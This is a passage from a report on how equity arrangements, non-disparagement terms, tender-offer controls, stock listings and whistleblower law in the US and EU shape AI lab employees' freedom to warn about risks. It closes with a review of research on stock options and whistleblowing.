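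The fourth principle was the most controversial. The signatories wanted companies not to retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. They argued that employees should be free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that this would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, which could itself be dangerous. He also warned that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings. His objection is reasonable, because employees whom colleagues no longer trust will learn less about what a lab is doing. It does not apply to the first principle, since people can criticise a company without revealing secrets.

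Hilton and colleagues also complained that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who advised the group for free, made the same point to the press.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, responded on the forum LessWrong to complaints that the company had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity. It had, however, included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had begun removing them in June.

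He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and conceded that some earlier agreements had been unclear on this. He said Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. In October 2024 the company added a similar commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules.

A severance agreement normally offers money that the company does not owe, so an employee who declines to sign loses only that payment and keeps the vested equity. A researcher with $3 million vested and a severance offer of $100,000 would have lost the $100,000 by refusing Anthropic's terms, but could have lost the $3 million by refusing OpenAI's. Both companies had asked people to stay quiet about their agreements, or at least left them unsure whether they could speak. The public learned of the terms only after former employees or outside critics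 had complained.

### Whistleblower law in the United States and Europe

No single law covers everything an AI lab employee might want to disclose. The table compares how the main ones apply to a frontier lab.

| Law and status | People it protects | Reports it protects | Remedy for lost equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011 | Anyone, at listed and private companies | Possible securities violations, to the SEC | None; the SEC can fine the company |
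| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in force since 2002 | Employees of listed companies | Fraud and securities violations, to federal authorities, Congress or a supervisor | Possible, as part of making the employee whole |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5, in force | Employees in California | Breaches of any law, to authorities or someone senior at the company | Possible, as damages |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Staff responsible for the most serious safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53, to authorities or responsible managers | None stated; court orders and legal fees |
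| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | AI-related breaches of federal law, security lapses and serious dangers, to authorities or internally | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, extended to the AI Act from August 2026 | Workers, former workers, contractors and shareholders | Breaches of EU law, internally, to authorities and sometimes in public | Compensation under national law |

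The first of these fits OpenAI's exit terms most closely. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting its staff about a possible violation. The rule expressly covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement, so a company can break the rule without carrying out the threat. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements had made employees give up the financial awards that the SEC offers whistleblowers.

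In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under the same rule. They alleged that the company's agreements had made employees waive these awards and obtain its consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The SEC does not normally confirm investigations, and no public case against OpenAI seems to have followed. Even a successful case would have had a narrow effect, because the rule protects employees who report securities violations to the SEC, such as a lab misleading investors about a model's safety. It does not protect an employee who tells a journalist that the model is dangerous.

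Employees get stronger protection once their company lists on a stock exchange. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its employees came under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act protects internal reports as well as those to the government, but again only if they concern fraud or a breach of the securities rules. Employees can't sign this protection away. An employee who wins a claim is entitled to whatever is necessary to make them whole, which can plausibly include equity that would have vested. OpenAI's employees won't be covered until their own company lists.

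SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, partly answers the complaint in the "right to warn" letter, because it can protect employees who warn about legal activity. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. That term covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports.

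The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests a model for its ability to help make biological weapons would presumably qualify. An engineer who trains the model might not, nor might a forecaster like Kokotajlo. SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent protected disclosures, but disclosures to the press are not protected. A lab could still offer an exit agreement that banned public criticism, provided it allowed reports to the authorities.

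A recent dispute at OpenAI shows why an employer's stated reason for a dismissal matters. The company dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers accused OpenAI of dismissing them because it put its corporate interests before safety. SB 53 would help them only if they held qualifying jobs and had made a protected disclosure. If they could show that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court could order the company to stop retaliating, but the law doesn't expressly provide for replacing unvested equity lost on dismissal.

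Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that the public currently hears about a lab's safety incidents only if the lab chooses to disclose them. That is largely right even under California's SB 53. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but the state exempts those reports from its public records law.

The proposed federal act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced with bipartisan support, would fill several of these gaps. It would protect a lab's whole workforce, not only its safety staff, and would make any agreement to waive its protections unenforceable. An employee could complain to the Department of Labor, then go to federal court if the department took too long. The bill provides for damages as well as double back pay, which alone might not match a large loss of equity.

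European law gives broader protection to people who go public. The EU directive covers them if an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. This resembles the fourth principle in the "right to warn" letter. The employer has to prove that a dismissal was not retaliation, and no contract can waive these rights. An OpenAI employee in Dublin can rely on them under Irish law. A colleague in San Francisco can send information to European regulators but would probably struggle to use European law against an American equity agreement.

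### Court rulings on forfeiture and clawback

Whistleblower law leaves open whether a company may take back vested equity for other reasons. Many American companies choose Delaware law for their equity agreements, and Delaware courts have recently favoured employers. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the state's supreme court upheld a partnership agreement that let the firm withhold payments it still owed to partners who left and competed with it. The court reasoned that such a clause gives people a choice between competing and collecting the money, rather than forbidding them to compete, and that judges should generally enforce it as written.

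Later that year, in *LKQ v. Rutledge*, the court extended this reasoning beyond partnerships. LKQ, a distributor of car parts, had given a plant manager restricted stock units on condition that he return the proceeds if he joined a competitor soon after leaving. He joined one, and LKQ sued for money from shares he had already sold. Under the ruling, a company can sometimes reclaim the value of equity after it has vested, and even after the employee has sold it.

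A lab could argue by analogy that a former employee may choose between criticising the company and keeping the shares. The analogy is uncertain because both cases concerned competition, and a court might find that silencing safety warnings harms the public. OpenAI's terms were also weaker because the manager at LKQ had agreed to the condition when he received the units, whereas OpenAI's employees had at most agreed in advance to sign a general release, which they could reasonably have understood as a promise not to sue. A lifelong ban on criticism was a new demand, and contract law usually requires a company to give something new in return.

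Employees in California can also invoke state law, which voids most noncompete agreements and bars employers from withholding earned wages. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), California's supreme court allowed a bank to cancel a broker's restricted stock because he had resigned before it vested and so had not earned it. That reasoning suggests that vested stock deserves more protection. However, a federal appeals court held in *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999) that stock options were not wages under California law, and it is unclear how judges would classify OpenAI's profit participation units.

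Even the seven-day deadline may have been lawful. California requires employers to give departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement, and seven days normally include five business days.

Other clawbacks are compulsory. If a listed American company corrects its accounts and the original figures had inflated executives' pay, it must recover some of their bonuses and performance-based shares. Such rules now apply to Anthropic, but they cover only a few senior people and give the company no power over critics.

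### The right to refuse work

Nearly all of these protections are for people who pass on information, and few help an employee who refuses to work on a release they believe is dangerous.

California's Labor Code has one of the few relevant exceptions, which bars employers from retaliating against an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would violate a law. By itself, this does little for someone who objects to a dangerous but lawful release. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a lab ordered employees to release a model before completing tests that its framework required, the release could breach SB 53, and an engineer who refused to help would have a good argument for protection. The argument depends on what the lab has promised, so a vague framework protects employees less than a precise one.

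Federal law protects some refusals to work, mainly when the workers' own safety or working conditions are at stake. Workplace safety rules let workers refuse a task that poses a real danger of death or serious injury to them if there is no time for an inspection. Labour law protects employees who stop work together over their own conditions. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the US Supreme Court sided with seven machinists who walked out of a freezing workshop. Researchers who stopped work together because a model endangered the public would have a much weaker claim, and those who supervise others would generally have none.

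## Company control over when staff can sell

Staff normally cannot sell shares in a private company without its permission, so even a lab that has promised never to cancel anyone's vested shares can still decide when, or whether, a particular person gets money for them.

### How a tender offer works

The company first finds a buyer, normally one or more investors, or decides to buy the shares itself. It settles on a price, usually close to the one in its latest funding round. It then decides who may take part, how much each person may sell and when the offer closes. Employees can accept or decline but have little chance to bargain.

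*Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* (Goldman, 2024) describes a sale of OpenAI employees' stock to the Japanese investor SoftBank in late 2024. SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share, in line with the $157 billion valuation from OpenAI's October funding round. Only people who had received their equity more than two years earlier could sell, up to $10 million each, and they had until December 24 to decide. About 400 current and former employees qualified. OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees at the time, so at least four in five could not sell any stock in this sale.

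Staff do not always get a good price. SpaceX chose which investors could buy from its employees, and in May 2022 those investors paid $70 a share. TechCrunch's *Internal SpaceX documents show the sweet stock deals offered to investors* (2024) calls this an enormous bargain compared with what investors paid elsewhere. Employees may accept a low price because they don't know when they will get another chance to sell, or whether they will be able to sell as much as they want. In 2024 the software company Rippling arranged a $590 million tender that excluded former employees who worked for any of eight competitors. The remaining holders still wanted to sell more than $2 billion of shares, according to Axios' *Rippling bans share sales by ex-employees who now work for rivals* (2024).

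An employee left out of a tender offer keeps their shares and waits for the next one or for a listing. Selling privately without permission is risky. *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have been cracking down on unauthorised sales, including sales through companies set up to hold the shares for someone else. Employees who wait may also owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it, as Wilson points out.

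### Why unsellable shares give the company a hold

Suppose an employee's family has $300,000 in savings and $1.7 million in vested shares, roughly Daniel Kokotajlo's position when he left OpenAI. The family will have $2 million before tax if the employee can sell everything at the next tender, but must wait for a listing if the company excludes the employee from the tender. Suppose the shares are equally likely to double or become worthless by then.

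On average the family loses nothing by waiting. But if each halving of wealth hurts equally, as in the earlier clawback example, an even chance of $300,000 or $3.7 million is worth the same to them as a certain $1.05 million or so, the geometric mean of the two. Being left out hurts them as much as losing $950,000, although they still own every share. This loss depends heavily on how risky the shares are, and would fall to about $190,000 if the shares could only gain or lose half their value.

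Exclusion is also an easier threat to carry out than a clawback. A company that leaves someone out of a voluntary sale takes nothing they could sue to get back, and it may be able to blame a shortage of buyers or a general eligibility rule. That person might find it hard to prove they were left out because of an interview they gave.

The company's control over sales affects current employees as well as former ones. A researcher thinking of criticising a release has to consider both the unvested equity they would lose if dismissed and how long they might have to wait to sell the rest. Like the threat of a clawback, this control continues after an employee leaves, and it lasts until the company goes public.

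### OpenAI's rules in 2024

OpenAI had held three rounds of tenders by June 2024: in mid-2021, in spring 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024. The last, which was under way when the board dismissed Sam Altman, valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). OpenAI told staff it would try to hold a tender about once a year, depending on how the company and the market were doing.

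CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) uses internal documents to describe OpenAI's rules for selling shares. Former employees usually sold months after current ones. In at least two tenders, they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell $10 million. Former employees who had joined a competitor could not take part in the official tender and instead sold directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved.

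These limits penalised people for leaving even if they kept every share. At a constant share price and with one tender a year, an employee with $20 million in vested equity could have sold it all in two tenders by staying but would have needed ten after resigning.

OpenAI could also exclude people from share sales altogether, and it warned in its exit papers that this could happen to anyone who did not sign. To sell, a former employee also had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI." This wording was so broad that someone who had publicly criticised the company could not be sure of being allowed to sell.

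A separate clause let OpenAI buy out anyone who had left, at any time, for the "fair market value" of their interest. This alarmed former employees, who had told the tax authorities that their units had a fair market value of $0 when granted and feared that OpenAI might use the same figure. OpenAI replied that it had never required a repurchase at $0. Even at a fair price, anyone bought out in early 2024 would have missed the steep rise in the company's valuation since then.

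The company said it treated the groups differently because it did not want to delay sales by current staff, and because it had to give every seller in the same tender certain information, which had included unannounced details of its deals with Microsoft. That is a sensible reason to keep a competitor's employees out of the same tender, but it does little to explain why other former employees could sell only a fifth as much as current ones.

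OpenAI also told CNBC that it had offered all eligible current and former employees a chance to sell at the same price, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed. If so, the company had not carried out the threat in its exit papers. But OpenAI decided who was eligible. In late May, one former employee asked whether OpenAI would exclude people from tenders under any circumstances, and had no answer by June 11, when CNBC published its report.

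### The changes of June 2024

Within two weeks OpenAI changed most of these rules, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported. Current and former employees would have the same selling limit, and people who had joined competitors could sell on the same terms as other former staff. OpenAI also said it would not enforce any clause that required people to sell their equity back at fair market value.

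OpenAI kept one advantage for current employees, giving them priority if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

In the SoftBank tender six months later, holders had about $2 billion of eligible stock, and SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion. The limit was now $10 million for both current and former employees. Eligible current employees were certain to be able to sell up to that limit, while OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million. If everyone had offered as much as they could, the $400 million left unsold would all have belonged to former employees, and some of them might have sold no more than under the old rules.

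Still, the new rules were an improvement for people who had left to compete. Goldman notes that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, seemed to qualify for the SoftBank tender if they still owned OpenAI shares.

The changes did not cover donation rounds, in which OpenAI let current employees give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit. For an employee who had planned to give away most of their shares, losing access to these rounds could matter more than a low selling limit. OpenAI later let former employees donate too, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

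### SpaceX's power to ban people from sales

SpaceX's rules for share sales went further than OpenAI's in addressing misconduct. In March 2024 TechCrunch reported, from internal documents, that SpaceX could ban current and former employees from tender offers if it decided they had committed "an act of dishonesty against the company" or broken its written policies. It could also buy back vested shares within six months of anyone's departure, and pay nothing for them if it had dismissed the person for cause.

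SpaceX normally held share sales twice a year, so employees in good standing didn't have to wait long. Someone banned from those sales could get cash for their shares only if the company went public, which might never happen. One former employee told TechCrunch that a ban "effectively zeros out your shares, at least for a long time", although the holder had already paid thousands of dollars in tax on them. The same person said the terms kept people under the company's control even after they left.

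TechCrunch's report does not identify anyone SpaceX had banned, so it is evidence that the company had this power and that employees feared it, but not of how often the company used it. An employee who wrote an open letter criticising Musk could not know in advance whether SpaceX would treat the letter as a breach of policy.

SpaceX listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, up from about $180 billion in December 2023. Anyone who had been banned from selling but had kept their shares would therefore have become much richer because of the ban. But that gain would not have helped someone who needed the money in 2024, and employees deciding whether to speak up could not have counted on it.

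### How sales loosen the hold, and waiting tightens it

Tenders have grown rapidly. The table shows the main recent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Sale | Amount sold | Company valuation | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2024 | About $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Less than the $5–6 billion that buyers wanted | $350 billion | Outside investors |
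| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |

More than 600 people sold OpenAI shares in October 2025, for an average of nearly $11 million each, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had raised the limit per person to $30 million, and about 75 people reached it. They received roughly a third of the money, and everyone else averaged about $8 million. For many, it was the first chance to sell since ChatGPT launched almost three years earlier.

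Even a partial sale can greatly weaken the company's hold. If the family in the example sells half its shares, it has $1.15 million in cash and $850,000 still in the company. Being left out of the next tender would then cost the equivalent of about $190,000 instead of $950,000. The cost falls by more than half because the family would no longer be ruined if its remaining shares became worthless.

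But the company's hold on an employee can grow again after a sale if the remaining shares rise in value. Suppose an employee had $50 million in vested OpenAI shares in October 2025 and sold $30 million. The company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion included $122 billion of new investment, so investors valued the existing shares at $730 billion, up from $500 billion. The employee's remaining $20 million would have become about $29 million, so they would have had almost as much left for the next sale as they had sold in October, although nobody could take back the $30 million they had already received.

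An upcoming tender gives employees a reason to postpone resigning or objecting publicly, much as a vesting date does. Under OpenAI's old limits, an employee with $10 million to sell who resigned just before a tender could have sold $8 million less in that round. The reason to wait has been weaker since June 2024, but it returns whenever the company expects more sellers than buyers. An employee who stays until the sale closes can then resign with the cash, but one who misses it may have to wait about a year for the next one.

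Recent hires wait the longest. In the October 2025 sale, OpenAI still required people to hold equity for two years before selling, so ending the vesting cliff that December did not by itself let new employees sell. Under the two-year rule, Andrew Ho, who left after eight months, would have had to wait until late 2027 to sell.

When OpenAI bought back shares from current and former employees in August 2026, it no longer needed outside investors to agree to the purchase, but it had to pay the $7 billion itself. That was nearly twice the $3.7 billion in cash it had used in the first quarter of the year. OpenAI also needs cash for computing, so it may not be able to repeat such buybacks often. According to 金融界, at the time of the buyback OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its listing until 2027.

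Anthropic's employees, by contrast, turned down some of the money on offer. 金融界 suggests that they expected a better price after a listing. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, by Augment, a company that deals in private shares, also reports that the sale attracted too few sellers because employees chose to keep their shares. The valuation at the November listing was indeed more than four times the one used in the sale.

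Many Anthropic employees could have sold more of their stake but chose not to, perhaps because they already had enough cash or were confident in the company. This complicates the idea that employees are trapped. Still, keeping their shares left them with more to lose from anything that delayed the listing or lowered the price.

### What a stock market listing changes

Going public takes away most of a company's power to choose who may sell. Once a lock-up ends, a former employee can sell vested shares through a broker to any buyer, and leadership cannot exclude a critic from selling. The lock-up follows a published timetable, so employees know roughly how long they will have to wait.

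Lock-ups customarily last 180 days. Anthropic had considered a longer one, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. It eventually chose to release shares in stages. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% will become available after the company publishes its results for 2026, as Fore reports. At the listing price, the stages look like this for two holdings, one equal to the average and one near the probable median:

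| When staff may sell | $44 million holding | $10 million holding |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading, 10% | $4.4 million | $1 million |
| After the 2026 results, another 35% | $15.4 million | $3.5 million |
| Later, the remaining 55% | $24.2 million | $5.5 million |

These are upper limits, before tax and the cost of exercising options. Employees can sell only vested equity, so a recent hire may have had nothing to sell on the first day.

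The terms also cover former employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes the first-day allowance as 10% of all locked-up securities held by current and former employees and consultants, and by directors and officers other than the founders. The final allowance was up to 315 million shares, which implies that the group held about 3.15 billion, including options and RSUs. That is about 350 million more than the options and RSUs counted earlier, and much of the difference is probably shares that people already owned outright.

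According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), about 1.3 billion other restricted shares, presumably mostly investors', can be sold in four batches between December 15 and February 2. Another 1.7 billion can be sold from the second full trading day after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. Over the following year, further batches are released roughly every two weeks after each set of results, until all the shares can be sold.

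Until then, employees have to bear any fall in the price. Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50, closed that day at $97.17, and closed at $81.91 on November 24. An employee with 100,000 vested shares could have sold 10,000 of them at the first day's close for about $970,000. The employee could not sell the other 90,000, which lost nearly $1.4 million in value over the next three trading days.

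By contrast, each of the seven founders sold almost 3.4 million shares in the offering itself, for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The sale was about 1.4% of each founder's holding, but it left them with far more liquid wealth than most of the employees who might one day have to refuse their instructions.

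Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk can't sell a single SpaceX share for a year*, reports that Musk himself has to wait longer to sell, until 366 days after the listing. SpaceX sold only 4% to 5% of its stock in the offering.

### Preset selling plans

Even after a lock-up ends, employees of a listed company can't always sell when they like. American law forbids them from trading on important information the public doesn't have. Many companies therefore let staff trade only during short windows after earnings reports.

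A researcher who learns that a forthcoming model has failed a serious safety test may know something that would lower the share price. The researcher cannot lawfully sell shares before warning the public, and the shares may lose value once the warning is out.

A preset selling plan, known in the United States as a 10b5-1 plan, can partly solve this. An employee who has no inside information decides how many shares to sell, and on what dates or at what prices, and a broker makes the sales. Ordinary employees must wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and directors and officers at least 90. If the employee later learns of a problem, sales under the plan can normally continue.

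Before its listing, Anthropic was considering requiring employees to use such plans, according to the news-summary site AskFuzz. The company was also considering treating all its employees as possible insiders, a label many companies apply only to executives and people who see financial data. The broader label is reasonable at a frontier lab, where an engineer may know before investors do that a new model is unusually capable or has failed a test.

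Preset plans would allow sales outside the usual windows, but employees would have less say over when they sold and how much. That tradeoff could suit someone who may one day want to refuse, because a researcher who sells a fixed number of shares every month builds up cash without asking a manager each time. However, the plan has to be in place before the researcher learns of a problem, so it does little for someone whose doubts begin with a failed safety test.

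## A shared interest in the share price: evidence on stock and whistleblowing

A researcher who knows that a model has failed a serious safety test, and who cannot lawfully sell shares until the failure is public, will lose money by disclosing it if the news lowers the share price. So will every colleague who holds shares. The researcher bears this loss even if managers never learn who disclosed the problem, and whistleblower laws don't compensate for it because it isn't retaliation.

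### What a fall in the price costs an employee

The median Anthropic employee probably has a stake of about $10 million. If a disclosure lowered the share price by 10%, that employee would lose about $1 million, and the staff as a whole would lose about $23 billion. Employees lost more when the price fell by 16% over the second to fourth days of trading, but they didn't have to choose that loss, as an employee deciding to make a disclosure would.

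Options can magnify the loss. If a share trades at $83, an option to buy it at $75 is worth $8 if the holder exercises it today. A 10% fall takes the share to $74.70, and exercising the option would then gain nothing. Anthropic's older options have such low exercise prices that they rise and fall almost exactly as shares do.

Silence has a cost too if the problem is likely to come out anyway. Let *S* be the value of the employee's stake and *d* the fraction by which the price would fall if the employee spoke now. Let *r* be the probability that the problem otherwise becomes public before the employee can sell, and *D* the fraction by which the price would then fall. On average, speaking now costs the employee

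*S* × (*d* − *r* × *D*)

For a $10 million stake and an immediate fall of 10%, the results vary widely:

| Chance that the problem comes out anyway | Fall in price if it does | Average effect of speaking now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Costs $1 million |
| 50% | 10% | Costs $500,000 |
| 50% | 40% | Saves $1 million |

The last row could describe a fraud that keeps growing, or a hidden flaw that eventually causes an accident. In either case, the stake is a reason to speak early. But an employee who expects to sell everything next month can treat *r* as close to zero, because someone else will own the shares when the problem comes out. The same stake may therefore deter someone about to sell from speaking and encourage someone who must hold for years.

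Economists have some reason to doubt that shares influence ordinary employees. Bergman and Jenter call it a puzzle that options are popular among the lower ranks of large organisations, because free riding should weaken any incentive. One employee in 5,000 who works harder barely moves the share price, and so gains almost nothing from the extra effort. The objection is much weaker for disclosure, since one person who exposes a serious problem can move the price alone.

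### Pressure from colleagues and motivated reasoning

Colleagues who would also lose money from a disclosure have a reason to discourage it. Someone who has just lost $1 million because of a teammate's disclosure may stop sharing information with that teammate or write them a poor review. Reporting anonymously protects the employee from this pressure and from retaliation by managers, but it doesn't stop the share price from falling.

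Colleagues may feel less common interest when a company shares its gains unevenly. Harvard Business Review's *Big CEO-Employee Pay Gaps Encourage Whistleblowing* (2025) describes a correlation between whistleblowing and the pay gap between executives and employees. Each of Anthropic's founders holds about 2,000 times as much as the median employee. But this gap is in wealth rather than pay, and it may cause little resentment among employees who have also become rich.

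A stake can also change what an employee believes. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to read evidence in the way that suits one's interests, usually without noticing. An employee who reasons this way concludes that the model is probably safe and that there is nothing to disclose, whereas one deterred by the direct financial loss keeps quiet despite thinking the model is dangerous.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed how easily this happens in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of participants, one playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant, read the same file on a lawsuit over a road accident and tried to negotiate a settlement for real money. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned their roles afterwards. Both groups had the same evidence and incentives,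 so the difference must have come from how they read the file.

Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, cite research that found a similar bias in moral judgement. People who benefit from an immoral act find it more tolerable than they otherwise would, and self-interest clouds accountants' moral reasoning, especially when money is at stake. This makes it plausible that a lab's shareholders underestimate the risks of its models, although the sums in that research were presumably tiny compared with the value of their shares.

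Beliefs can also determine who holds the shares. Anthropic's employees could have sold more of their stock early in 2026 but chose to keep it, and those who kept the most were probably the most confident in the company. If large shareholders at a lab worry less about AI than other people do, owning shares may have made them more confident, but they may also have kept their shares because they were already confident.

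Once employees sell their shares, a fall in the price no longer costs them money directly, but those who have spent five years coming to believe that the company is careful will probably still believe it.

### Option grants at companies accused of misreporting

The best-known evidence that equity keeps employees quiet comes from companies accused of falsifying their accounts. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) used shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2011 to identify 663 such companies, with 784 cases covering 1,243 years of alleged violations.

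Call and colleagues compared the accused firms with every other firm in a large database of executive pay that faced no such allegation, according to Columbia Business School, where Rajgopal taught, so they did not build this comparison group by pairing each accused firm with a similar unaccused one. They also compared the accused firms with themselves in other years.

Posner (2016) gives the average grants to ordinary employees, meaning those below the executive ranks, as a percentage of each company's shares:

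| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff |
|---|---|
| Accused firms, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused firms, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused firms, after discovery | 1.67% |
| Control firms | 1.62% |

While misreporting, accused firms granted about 50% more stock options than control firms, a gap of 0.87 percentage points. But 0.55 points of that gap existed before the misreporting began, and only 0.32 appeared with it. Grants fell by a larger amount after the misreporting was discovered, though a company in a scandal has other reasons to cut them. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, puts the excess over firms not accused at only 14%, which is far below the raw gap and close to the accused firms' increase over their own earlier grants.

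The result that bears most directly on AI labs is about whistleblowing. Accused firms where an employee blew the whistle had granted options on 1.37% of their shares during the misreporting, while those that avoided whistleblowing had granted 2.44%, or 78% more. The options that employees already held differed by almost the same proportion, 3.47% of shares against 6.14%. (These averages evidently come from a slightly different sample, because the overall figure of 2.49% is higher than both 1.37% and 2.44%.)

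The share-price mechanism fits this case well. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, so options granted during that time have an inflated exercise price. Employees who hold these options gain only if the deception continues. If a company grants options at $40 and the share price falls to $30 when the truth comes out, the options are worth nothing unless the price recovers.

Whistleblowers targeted only about 10% of the companies, according to Morris, so the comparison depends on roughly 65 firms. The data also include only firms that someone caught. If options kept some frauds hidden for good, the data omit those cases, and the true effect is larger than the measured one.

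Call and colleagues suggest that managers grant the options partly to discourage whistleblowing. One of the researchers told the Wall Street Journal, "Companies compensate you for not speaking up." Even if this suggestion about managers' motives is wrong, equity could still discourage AI lab employees from speaking up.

The labs' grants are also far larger. Anthropic's outstanding options alone amounted to about 10% of the company at its listing, compared with the 6.14% that employees held at the firms without whistleblowers. The difference per person is probably much greater. At a company worth $1 billion with 5,000 employees, 6.14% of the shares would be worth about $12,000 per employee. A pattern found among people with stakes of that size may not hold for people with $10 million.

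### Sloan's reply and later evidence

In a discussion of the paper in the same journal, Sloan (2016) argued that the evidence was "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and called for more research to rule out other explanations. Call and colleagues had used the word "circumstantial" themselves, because they could not observe why any particular employee did or did not blow the whistle.

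One of Sloan's alternative explanations is a shortage of cash. A company that is running out of money may be tempted to improve its reported results, and may also pay its staff in options because it can't afford salaries. The other is an overvalued share price. Managers who have inflated the price can pay employees in options relatively cheaply, because the options are overvalued too.

Either could explain why accused firms granted more options, even if no one was trying to buy silence. They are weaker explanations for why whistleblowing was rarer at the firms that granted the most. Company size might account for some of that, because a large company has more employees who could report a fraud and its grants tend to be a smaller percentage of its shares.

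Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, tested both of Sloan's explanations on earnings management. This means using accounting judgements or business decisions to mislead people about a company's performance, and it need not amount to fraud. Across 9,508 company-years from 2004 to 2016, firms managed their earnings more when ordinary employees held more options. The link persisted after Holderness and colleagues controlled for executives' incentives and permanent differences between firms. Neither a shortage of cash nor overvaluation explained it.

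Firms with more staff options offered customers excessively lenient credit, which brings sales forward, and produced more goods than they needed, which spreads fixed costs over more units and lowers the reported cost of each one sold. They did not bend their accounting judgements more. Ordinary employees have to grant the credit and make the extra goods, so this result is closer to evidence about refusal than Call and colleagues' is. It concerns whether staff go along with a questionable practice rather than whether they report it.

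Holderness and colleagues could not tell, however, whether employees had started these practices or executives had ordered them. They also acknowledge that other changes, such as aggressive internal budget targets, may accompany the grants. The link was weaker at companies with more independent boards and stronger at companies with fewer employees, where free riding is less of a problem and colleagues watch one another more closely.

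### Experiments on stock pay and reporting

An experiment can assign people different kinds of stock at random, so the type of company that grants it cannot explain the result. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared restricted stock with stock that managers were free to sell, and varied the reward for whistleblowing. When large rewards were available, managers with restricted stock were more likely to report than those with unrestricted stock. Without large rewards, restricted stock could make whistleblowing systems less effective.

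A manager with unrestricted shares can avoid a loss by selling before anyone reports the fraud, but one with restricted shares has to hold them as the price falls. A large reward may make reporting the second manager's best way to recover some of the money, but without one that manager may prefer to hope that nobody finds out. Most AI lab employees are closer to the holders of restricted stock, because their company is private or a lock-up has not ended.

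For a working paper that they were still revising, Scheetz and colleagues recruited 211 people who had received stock options from an employer, most of them managers or executives. The participants read about a department manager who gets about 80% of their yearly pay in options and discovers that a superior is overstating the company's earnings. Depending on the version, the first 25% of the options vested either the next day or in four years. The share price was $30, and the exercise price was either $20, which made the options valuable, or $40, which did not. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report the superior through an anonymous hotline.

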